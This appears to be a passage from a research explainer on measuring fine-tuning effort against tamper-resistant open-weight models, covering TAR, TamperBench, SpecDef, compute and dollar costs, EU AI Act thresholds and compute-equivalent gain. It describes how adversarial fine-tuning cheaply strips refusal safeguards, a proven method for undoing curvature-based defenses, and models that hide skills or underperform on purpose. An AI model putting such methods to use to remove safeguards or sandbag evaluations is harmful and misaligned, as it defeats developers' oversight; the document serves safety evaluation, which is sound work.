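The number of fine-tuning steps TAR withstands depends on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, accuracy rose only from 29.0 to 30.7 percent in 510 steps, so a developer who tested only that rate could truthfully report resistance to 500 steps. At five times that rate, the same model passed 60 percent in about 126 steps.

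The bottom row and the claim about 10,000 steps come from very different tests, so they conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific documents and used versions of the exam that are harder to game. Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions and tested the model on others from the same exam, so part of the gain may come from learning how its questions tend to work. Still, the model saw only 756 examples (126 steps with batches of 6), which is less than one pass through the questions. The result shows that resistance to 10,000 steps on one kind of data doesn't set a minimum for the number of steps needed on another. The filtered model did take about twice as many steps as TAR at the highest rate, which favors filtering, but it is also a different and weaker base model.

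### Claimed resistance and outside tests

Developers of defenses often report that their models withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, tests by outsiders show that even methods designed to resist tampering withstand several hundred steps at best, and many defenses fail within dozens.

Their comparison gives one side in examples and the other in steps. Three hundred steps at a batch size of 64 present 19,200 examples, counting repeats, so "tens of thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" could describe the same run. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look clearer than the original wording supports.

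There is still good reason to think the gap is real. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their defenses with runs of up to 500 steps and batches of up to 128. When Rosati and colleagues tested the released TAR model, they needed 66 steps with batches of 6, or about 400 presentations, so their figure is much lower in either unit. Qi and colleagues and Che and colleagues had also found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and that it damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

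Casper and colleagues' figure of several hundred steps applies to defenses added after pretraining. They consider filtering more promising, but the 10,000-step result comes from the team that built the filtered models, and Casper was one of its two lead authors. An outside team would need to repeat the test with its own data and settings before the 10,000-step figure deserved as much trust as the several hundred.

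### What TamperBench holds fixed

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so that developers would no longer choose the tests for their own defenses. The toolkit applies nine kinds of tampering and scores every model the same way. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A tampered model counts only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge exam, has fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this condition, the search can favor models too damaged to be much use to an attacker. In one case, maximizing harmfulness alone lowered Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59 percent to 18 percent.

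For each fine-tuning method, an automatic search tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful model that meets the condition. The learning rate can vary a thousandfold and the number of steps from 16 to 1,024. This is close in spirit to S(B), the best score of any recipe within a budget, although the search covers a limited family of recipes. The batch size stays at 16, which makes step counts comparable within the benchmark. (The setting is per device, so a run spread over two processors would ordinarily use 32 examples in each step.)

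Tampering succeeded on all 21 models in the main comparison, including five with added defenses, and the worst result for each was above 0.74. Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but models with 32 and 70 billion were no harder to tamper with in smaller trials.

The experiments also show that a defense can look excellent in a weak test and fail in a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues weakened their test to at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data, and tuned two defenses to withstand it. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this test from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength test, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher on every model with either defense, tuned or not.

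In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1, raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 also helped the attacker, increasing the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

TamperBench can't yet settle the argument about filtering, because its published experiments test models that refuse harmful requests rather than models that lack dangerous knowledge. Its search also stops at 1,024 steps, so it could not confirm a claim about 10,000.

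### Defenses that slow training down

Some defenses leave a model's answers alone and try to make further training slow. Rosati and colleagues analyze these with a standard result from optimization theory. Let L measure the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change as the weights move. When L is large, the trainer has to use a small learning rate, roughly 1/L, or the updates overshoot. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε the excess loss the trainer will accept. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, even the best method that uses only slopes has a guarantee of the form

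steps needed ≥ √(2LD²/ε) − 1

so quadrupling the curvature roughly doubles the steps. Increasing D would also work, but a pretrained model usually starts close to a good solution for any task it might be fine-tuned on. That leaves L.

Their own defense, SpecDef, raises L by rescaling some of the model's weight matrices and inserting others that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay practically the same. Ordinary fine-tuning then breaks the model. The researchers counted steps until fine-tuning succeeded or the model broke down, whichever came first. At the highest learning rate, the count was 10 for both the undefended Llama and a strongly defended one. By then the undefended model had reached 60.9 percent. The defended one, which had unlearned the subject beforehand and started at 20.4 percent, was still at 19.5, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary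 text, had at least doubled.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker can undo this kind of protection with modest resources. The defender inflates the largest singular value of the weight matrices, M, which is the greatest factor by which any of them can stretch its input. An attacker who makes the model about k times larger in the right way can reduce M to its k-th root. If the defender has pushed M to a million, a model twice as large brings it down to 1,000, and one three times as large brings it down to 100. The resources the attacker needs therefore grow in proportion to the size of the model, but only with the logarithm of M.

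In one experiment, the researchers protected every eligible layer of a small model with about 360 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about 4 times as large, and undoing a multiplier of 10 million required one about 10 times as large. The average time per step rose from 2.7 seconds to 7.5. In another experiment, with one protected layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the enlarged models relearned the biology exam in 30 to 130 steps, compared with 30 to 80 for the unprotected model. A plot against steps would show a defense that first looks impassable and then seems to vanish, because the axis leaves out the extra compute that each step takes on a larger model.

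The proof assumes a layered network in which only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Rosati and colleagues argue that common architectures meet this condition under mild assumptions. The proof doesn't count against using such defenses to prevent accidents, such as a company accidentally removing a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it on customer records. Filtering seems to fall outside the theorem, because faster training doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

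### Where steps are a fair axis

Steps work well when the model, recipe and batch size are fixed and the examples are of similar length, because measuring presentations or compute instead would only rescale the axis. For example, *Deep Ignorance* compares filtered and unfiltered models that have the same architecture, saw the same number of tokens in pretraining, and went through the same fine-tuning. If one curve lies below the other at step 5,000, filtering is the likely reason. However, the paper's figure of 10,000 steps doesn't carry over to another model or dataset.

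A shared axis of steps can show how many updates two models of different sizes need, but not how much compute those updates take. If researchers have to compare different recipes, they should at least report the batch size, the length of the examples, the number of distinct examples and the learning rate alongside the number of steps. A reader can use the first three to work out the number of presentations and tokens, as in the check on the 305 million above. The learning rate can't be converted this way, so a fair test has to try several.

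Even within one recipe, the planned length of a run can affect the result, because trainers commonly raise the learning rate gradually at the start and lower it towards the end. Rosati and colleagues raised it over the first tenth of each run (51 of 510 steps), so a model that passed the threshold at step 10 had reached only about a fifth of the stated rate. In a run planned for 100 steps, it would have reached the full rate by step 10. A developer with a budget of 1,000 steps should plan a run of that length rather than use the score at step 1,000 of a longer run.

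## How is a fine-tuning run converted into FLOPs and dollars?

Multiplying the number of steps by the batch size and the length of the examples gives the number of tokens. The token count and the size of the model give the FLOPs, which can be converted into dollars using the speed and rental price of a GPU. By this calculation, the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost roughly $26.

### From tokens to FLOPs

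Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the products. Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. At each layer this involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward one: tracing the error back to the layer below, and finding how the layer's own weights should change. Together they cost another 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the total is

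C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOPs, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. O'Brien and colleagues start from it too. (Their appendix puts the backward pass at 2 × P × D, which must be a slip, since the factor would then be 4.)

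The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In the *Deep Ignorance* models, this adds about 4 percent for passages of 2,048 tokens, but it would add about 60 percent for passages of 32,000. The formula also counts each calculation only once, but trainers often save memory by having the GPU discard intermediate results and recompute them. This takes roughly one extra forward pass and raises the factor from 6 to 8. Adding the 4 percent for comparing tokens gives 8.3, which is what O'Brien and colleagues measured in their pretraining runs.

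### Adapters, mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning

Low-rank adapters save less compute than their small size suggests. The model still needs its full forward pass, and the backward pass still has to propagate the error through the frozen layers to reach the adapters below them. Training skips only the calculation of how each frozen weight should change, which cuts compute by about a third, from about 6 to about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token.

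Adapters save much more memory than compute. A common setup for full fine-tuning stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the weight at two levels of precision along with its gradient and two running averages. A model with 6.9 billion parameters therefore needs about 110 gigabytes, more than the 80 that an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, usually has. With adapters, the original weights are frozen and need only 2 bytes each, or about 14 gigabytes in all. Switching to adapters moves a curve only slightly to the left on a FLOPs axis, but it may determine whether someone with a single GPU can do the run.

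In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, so P is the number of active parameters, the ones a given token uses. Fine-tuning a model with 120 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, on 305 million tokens (the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* test) would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. That is less than the 6.9-billion-parameter dense model needs. But the GPUs still have to hold all 120 billion parameters, which at 16 bytes each fill at least 24 H100s.

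Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating attempts. Writing a token takes a forward pass but no backward pass, so

C ≈ (2 × P × tokens written) + (6 × P × tokens trained on)

Generation accounts for a quarter of the total compute if the model trains once on everything it writes, and 77 percent if it writes ten tokens for each one it trains on. The expert-iteration experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues had about a ten-to-one ratio if the solutions were all of similar length. Counting only the training would then have missed about three quarters of the compute.

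Generation can take an even larger share of the time. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPU must read the weights from memory again for each token, so much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity often goes unused. If the GPU reaches 40 percent of its top speed in training but only 10 percent in generation, generation takes 57 percent of the GPU time even when the model trains on everything it writes.

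Token counts grow quickly on long tasks. If a model made 16 attempts at each of the 264 hacking challenges in the gpt-oss study and wrote 20,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the challenges would produce about 84 million tokens. Four passes would produce more tokens than the whole *Deep Ignorance* test. The total would also have to include any separate model that grades the attempts and the computers that run the simulated targets. GPU FLOPs don't include the cost of those computers.

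### The price of 10,000 steps

To convert FLOPs into GPU time, divide by the speed that the hardware really achieves:

GPU-hours = C ÷ (3,600 × H × U)

H is the GPU's peak speed in FLOPs per second, and U is its utilization, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Multiplying the GPU-hours by an hourly rental price gives the cost. The table applies this to one fine-tuning run from *Deep Ignorance*, using an assumed rental price.

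| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.86 billion |
| Training tokens, both passes | 305 million |
| Training compute | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Peak speed of an H100 | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second |
| Utilization | 40 percent |
| Time on one H100 | 8.8 hours |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $26 |

The run would cost $18 at $2 an hour and $44 at $5 an hour. The same paper offers some support for the 40 percent utilization. O'Brien and colleagues report 56 percent for pretraining, but they count the repeated calculations as useful work. Counting only the 6 × P × D that training strictly requires lowers the figure to about 41 percent. People with less practice or a less convenient setup could get considerably lower utilization. The full run also wouldn't fit on one 80-gigabyte H100 without some way of saving memory, but two GPUs would take about half as long and cost about the same.

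O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 GPU-hours. H200s do arithmetic as fast as H100s. They did four runs, two of them with adapters, and their wording could mean 17 hours for each run or for all four. If each run took 17 hours, utilization was only about 10 percent and a run would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. If all four took 17 hours together, the average is about $26 a run, in line with the estimate. Either way, the estimate is within an order of magnitude of the actual cost.

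Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost is about right for a model of this size, but the time depends on how many tokens each step processes. On one H100, 1,000 steps like those in *Deep Ignorance* take about 53 minutes, and 10,000 take nearly nine hours. With examples of 200 tokens instead of about 2,000, the same 1,000 steps would take under six minutes. An attacker could also finish sooner by renting more GPUs for a shorter time. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would cost about ten times as much to train on the same text, or roughly $270, which most people able to use the result could still afford.

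### FLOPs or dollars

A run's FLOP count doesn't depend on hardware or prices, so an evaluator can compare a run of 1.26 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in 2025 with a test in 2030 without knowing what either cost. However, the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so two runs with the same FLOP count can differ by a factor of two in GPU time.

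A more serious problem is that FLOPs leave out most of what fine-tuning costs. One of the two invented recipes from the first section trains the model on 100 expert-written examples ten times each, and the other trains it on 10,000 AI-generated examples once each. If each example has 500 tokens and the model has 6.9 billion parameters, training costs about 4 cents with the first recipe and 43 cents with the second. Labor costs $10,000 for the first and $500 for the second, and generating the second recipe's 5 million tokens might add $50, at an assumed $10 per million. The first recipe uses a tenth of the FLOPs but costs about 18 times as much overall. Training accounts for less than a thousandth of the total cost in both cases.

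Dollars can combine GPU time, data, labor and failed runs in one total, and most people think about budgets this way, but prices change. At $3 an hour, $1,000 buys about 4.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 38 runs like the one in the table. If rental prices halved, it would buy 76. An open-weight model stays available for years, so a developer who tests up to "$1,000 of compute" at release has not covered what $1,000 will buy later. It would be safer to convert the budget into FLOPs at the lowest rental price expected over the period that matters, and test up to that number.

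It is harder to predict how fast prices will fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold per year. For example, a score of 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The decline slows from about 66 percent per quarter when a level of performance is first reached to about 32 percent per quarter two years later.

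It would be a mistake to apply the 13-fold figure to fine-tuning. The $26 run would then cost $2 after a year and 15 cents after two, and nothing in the data supports that. Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to get answers from whichever model is cheapest at the time, and much of the decline can come from newer models that do the same work with less computing. Somebody who fine-tunes a particular released model is stuck with its number of parameters, so 6 × P × D doesn't shrink. That person benefits mainly from cheaper computing, and by Roodman and Bye's comparison the cost of reaching a score has fallen six times faster than the cost of compute. (An attacker could switch to a newer model, of course, but then the old model's elicitation curve no longer applies.)

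The 13-fold figure is more relevant to training data. If another AI model writes the examples or grades the attempts, the fine-tuner pays for answers, which is what Roodman and Bye priced. The rate of decline still depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another.

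Rental prices may also rise for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's publications, reported in November 2026 that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeded supply. A budget in dollars is therefore hard to interpret without its date and the hourly rental price used to calculate it.

### The last run and the whole project

The $26 covers one run by people who already have the data and know which settings to use. Finding good settings takes more runs. TamperBench, for instance, tries 40 combinations of settings for each method. If each trial were as large as the run in the table, the search would cost about $1,060.

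The pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* is a real example of the same gap. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training one model from start to finish takes about 15,600 GPU-hours, or about $47,000 at $3 an hour. Their computing contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000, about ten times as much. Part of the difference is that they trained several models, but reproducing their findings, rather than one of their models, would cost closer to the larger sum.

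The gap can be much wider. A competent team might spend about $1 million on an elicitation project, trying many approaches before it arrives at a small, carefully chosen dataset. The final run on that dataset might use $1,000 of computing time. The success then appears at $1,000 if the axis shows the cost of the final run, and at $1 million if it shows the cost of the project. The first group to succeed has to spend the larger amount, but anyone who later gets the dataset and the settings can repeat the result for the smaller one.

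An evaluator who spends $1,000 in total and fails has therefore learned little about what the million-dollar team could achieve, even though that team's final run cost no more. A cheap attempt can fail for reasons such as a poor learning rate or badly formatted data. If the same attempt fails today and succeeds in ten years because people know more about fine-tuning, the first failure was mostly due to the method. A failure after a long and expensive search is much better evidence that the model lacks the skill.

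For this reason, a developer should report the total compute of all its runs, including the failed ones, alongside the compute of the run on the curve. Readers can use the total to judge how hard the evaluators tried and the single-run figure to see how much compute somebody would need to repeat the result.

### Effort as a share of the original training

Some researchers state effort as a share of the compute or money that went into the original training. For full fine-tuning the share is easy to calculate. The number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, which leaves

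share = fine-tuning tokens ÷ original training tokens

The *Deep Ignorance* run used 305 million tokens on a model that had seen 550 billion, so its share was about 0.055 percent.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated from published results that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. Teaching a model to answer questions with a web browser took about 0.01 percent, and training GPT-3 to follow instructions took about 0.3 percent. The largest share in the survey, about 10 percent, was for fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and mathematical texts. These 2023 figures exclude human labor and the compute needed to run the model afterwards. One technique in the survey, which has the model explore and compare several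 lines of reasoning, needed no fine-tuning but used about 100 times as much compute per answer.

A rule of thumb in discussions of evaluation allows about 1 percent of the original training budget for getting a model to do something. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, that would be 5.5 billion tokens, 18 times as many as in the actual test. The rule requires a serious attempt, and the allowance grows with the model. However, training on that scale might teach the model something new. That hardly matters in a test for misuse, because an attacker gains either way, but it is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model was hiding a skill it already had.

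The rule also breaks down when a developer has many capabilities to check. If 1,000 dangerous skills each need a separate attempt at 1 percent of training compute, the tests will use ten times as much compute as the original training. If the developer instead splits 1 percent evenly across all of them, each skill gets 0.001 percent. For the *Deep Ignorance* models, this would be 5.5 million tokens per skill, or under ten minutes on one H100. At that level of effort, some attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

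An attacker who wants a model to do one harmful thing can spend the whole budget on it, so a developer who divides a budget of 1 percent among 1,000 skills has tested each skill only against an attacker with a thousandth of that budget.

Evaluators might get around this by making about ten expensive elicitation attempts on randomly chosen skills. If the model underperforms because of a general tendency to hold back, training it to perform at its full ability on those ten may remove the tendency everywhere, and one cheap test of each remaining skill could then be enough. This is plausible for reluctance but much less so for missing knowledge, because learning virology doesn't teach a model to break into networks, and each subject needs its own data.

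### The European threshold for modified models

European regulation already compares fine-tuning compute with the compute used to train the original model. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models have to document them, and providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", also have to assess and reduce the dangers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change.

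If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a fixed number instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold. Elicitation runs usually fall far below it. The *Deep Ignorance* run would have had to be about 600 times as large to reach it, and even the 10 percent in the survey by Davidson and colleagues is well short. Small models trained on a lot of data can be fine-tuned especially heavily before they reach the threshold. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a company could fine-tune it on almost 12 trillion more without crossing the line.

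The same share means very different sums for different models. The costs below assume H100s at 40 percent utilization and $3 an hour.

| Original training compute | Cost of 1 percent | Cost of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs (*Deep Ignorance*) | $480 | $16,000 |
| 10²³ FLOPs | $2,100 | $70,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOPs | $210,000 | $7 million |

The *Deep Ignorance* models are below 10²³ FLOPs, the level at which the guidelines would ordinarily treat a language model as general-purpose. At the other end of the table, the adversary in the gpt-oss study had perhaps a seven-figure compute budget. $1 million would buy only about a seventh of the compute needed to reach the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs.

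The Commission also decided which operations to count. For models with systemic risk, the total includes the compute for generating private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer throws away. It leaves out failed experiments whose results the developer discards, the training of a larger model from which a smaller one learns, and tests of the finished model. The total therefore covers somewhat more than the final run but much less than the whole project. Estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, which would matter for a run near the threshold but not for one 600 times below it.

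The Commission's guidelines justify the threshold on the grounds that a modification this large can be expected to change a model significantly. But much smaller modifications can also do so. Four good demonstrations restored most of a password-locked model's ability to write code, using compute that would be a negligible share of the original training compute. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability, and its guidelines are not binding and may change.

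The law is also meant for companies that put models on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Somebody who secretly fine-tunes a downloaded model to plan a crime is unlikely to submit the required documents, however much compute the run takes.

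## How can the gain be stated as equivalent training compute?

The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model improves. Researchers can state the improvement in units of training compute by estimating how much larger the original training run would have had to be to produce it. Davidson and colleagues call this factor the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Their survey covers fine-tuning and other post-training enhancements, such as better prompts, tools, and programs that let a model work as an agent. An enhancement with a CEG of 5 raises a model's score as much as training the model with five times the compute would have.

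### The calculation

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

Ideally the models are compute-optimal, meaning no smaller compute budget could have reached the same score. Davidson and colleagues also assume that the extra compute in step 3 goes into general training, not examples of the task.

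CEG belongs on the vertical axis of an elicitation curve, although its unit makes it look like a measure of effort. If an evaluator spends $100 on fine-tuning and gets a CEG of 20, the $100 is the effort and the 20 is the gain. Plotting CEG as effort would make the technique that improved the model most appear to have taken the most work.

One of the survey's clearest cases comes from Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who tested GPT-3 models on grade-school mathematics. They had a model with about 6.7 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, then fine-tuned it to judge which solutions were correct. On new problems, the original model wrote 100 candidate solutions, and the fine-tuned one, called a verifier, picked the candidate it rated highest. This combination outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had only ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. Both models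 had seen 300 billion tokens in their original training, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute, in proportion to its size. The CEG is therefore above 26.

Training the verifier took about 150 million tokens, or 0.05 percent of the original training compute. At the previous section's H100 speed and price, that costs about $13, or perhaps $30 including generating the 750,000 practice solutions. Training the 175-billion-parameter model would cost about $660,000, compared with $25,000 for the small one. However, each answer takes about 200 times as much compute as before, because the system writes 100 solutions and rates them all.

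A fair report of an enhancement therefore gives its costs beside its gain, as in these cases from the survey:

| Enhancement | CEG | Fine-tuning, as a share of original training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a web browser | above 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | above 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
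| Prompt to reason step by step | above 9 on several tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent program | above 10 on coding | none | about 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on clean scientific text | about 5 to above 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

In the web browser case, using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than increasing the model's size from 13 to 175 billion parameters did.

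Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20, even though fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For someone who needs only a few answers, even a hundredfold rise in the compute per answer costs little. The CEG figures are initial estimates from 2023, and Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They have little confidence in the individual figures but consider them informative taken together. The estimates could still be too high overall, because researchers are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their technique look good.

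### Extrapolating from two models

The verifier case needed no curve fitting, because a larger model without the enhancement was available to compare against. When even the largest available model scores too low, step 3 requires extrapolation. The simplest assumption is log-linear scaling, in which every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If two plain models differ by a factor r in compute and by g points in score, an enhancement worth Δ points has

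CEG = r^(Δ/g)

Davidson and colleagues applied this to LATS, which has a model explore a tree of possible actions and reflect on its failures. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-3.5 scored 71 with LATS and 32 with an earlier agent method called ReAct, a difference of 39 points. With plain prompts, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and the team assumed it took 10 times as much compute to train. The estimate is therefore 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the training compute.

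That figure is based on only two models, and small changes to the inputs change it a lot. If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the result would be about 90, and with a gap of 10 points it would be about 8,000. If GPT-4 had taken 5 times as much compute instead of 10, the result would be about 66. The exact compute is not public for either model. The survey's lower figure for LATS, above 10 on coding, depends on the same guess about compute but needs no extrapolation, since GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompts.

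The log-linear method fails more visibly on Minerva, Google's PaLM model after further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers. The researchers also tried majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer. Fitting a line to the plain PaLM models gives these values:

| Test | CEG of fine-tuning alone | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
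| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 5 | 12 |

Even for the smallest PaLM model, which has 8 billion parameters, a factor of 1,200,000 would mean a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, more than 2,000 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these values implausibly high.

This follows from the formula. Plain PaLM models improved slowly on MATH, a set of competition problems, so g was small and the exponent was large. A CEG can therefore be enormous either because the enhancement is very good or because ordinary scaling barely raises scores on that test, and the number alone doesn't show which. If scaling doesn't help at all, g is zero and the CEG is infinite. Comparing the models directly is much safer here. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored the 540-billion-parameter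 PaLM on MATH, so the gain from fine-tuning is above 67, and this estimate doesn't require a fitted line.

### One enhancement, many values

The same enhancement can have very different CEGs on different tests. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times its training compute on factual and mathematical questions, but little on translation. Fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions had a CEG of more than 3,900 when measured by human raters' preferences, which the training had optimized, but did not improve its results on many standard language tests.

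The estimate also depends on the family of models. Prompting PaLM to reason step by step had a CEG of about 9 on some mathematics problems. But the largest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size. A well-balanced model with the same compute would have scored higher, and the CEG would have been lower. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a set of Anthropic models, they got only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the method gave a meaningless 0.05.

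The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends on the baseline. A verifier trained on human ratings of each reasoning step has a CEG of about 8, measured against another verifier rather than the bare model.

Scale is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Suppose an enhancement lifts a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to the score of a plain model trained with 10²⁴. By the definition above, the enhancement's CEG is 10. The CEG could also be defined by how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the plain 10²³ model. If the enhancement does little for weak models, the enhanced model might need half as much compute, which makes the CEG 2. The two definitions agree only when an enhancement is worth the same factor at every scale.

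*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats CEG as a function of compute and measures it by training small models with and without particular changes. Replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer that modern language models use gave a CEG of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. Other changes, such as a better optimizer, gave about the same CEG at every scale tested. The experiments covered pretraining, but the finding that a gain can depend on scale applies to any use of CEG.

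The gain from fine-tuning can also depend on scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares small models trained with 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on puzzles whose answers are sequences of moves. Fine-tuning on the answers alone raised the single-try success rate at every scale. With 16 tries per puzzle, its advantage over the original model shrank as the models grew, so the CEG would depend on whether models get one try or 16.

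### Combining enhancements

When someone modifies a released model with several enhancements at once, multiplying their CEGs can overstate the combined gain. Multiplying CEGs amounts to adding points on a log-linear scale, which can't continue for long because scores stop at 100 percent and two enhancements often correct the same mistakes. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

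In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, proposed a rule for combinations. They sorted enhancements into five categories, estimated a CEG for each category on an "average task", and ranked these from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄. The total is

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴), with M = 0.6

The largest gain counts in full, and each later one counts for less. The estimates for late 2023 were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for agent programs and 16 for tools. Under this rule, the total is about 45,000, while simple multiplication gives about 860 million. The total depends heavily on M, rising from about 1,200 when M is 0.3 to about 2.4 million when M is 0.8.

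Lifland and colleagues call their constant arbitrary, and their evidence was limited. One pair of enhancements combined better than they expected. Compared with plain prompting on HotpotQA, ReAct alone added 9 points, LATS alone added 39, and the two together added 49, so their gains multiplied in full. But they also argue that no enhancement could make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would cap the total for that model and task below 10,000. The 45,000 for an average task in 2023 exceeds that cap, which is a reason to distrust either the inputs or the rule.

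Lifland and colleagues used the techniques' publication dates to estimate that enhancements add about one order of magnitude of CEG per year. Values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 give 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude per year. At the central estimate, three years of enhancements would make a released model as good as one trained with 1,000 times the compute, but the range is about 60 to 60,000 times.

They ask readers not to take the estimate too seriously. Many inputs are educated guesses, and the average task isn't well defined. Newer enhancements also tend to use more compute, so part of the trend reflects that extra compute. On the other hand, the list probably misses many enhancements whose CEG nobody could calculate. They conclude that CEG has "serious flaws" and tentatively advise forecasters to focus on raw performance instead, especially over long periods.

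### Fine-tuning and the scale at which abilities appear

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, with scores staying at chance up to a certain scale and then beginning to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task moves this point toward weaker models, and that more data moves it further. This links the number of fine-tuning examples to an equivalent amount of original training. Unlike most figures in the 2023 survey, the result comes from experiments designed for the purpose.

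The team used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, saved at many stages of their training. They ranked the models by L, the loss on ordinary text, which falls as models get stronger, and described the score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score of a model that has not yet acquired the ability, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. A sets how fast it rises after that. With D fine-tuning examples, E is roughly k × (log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants fitted to the results. E rises as D grows, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, begin to succeed.

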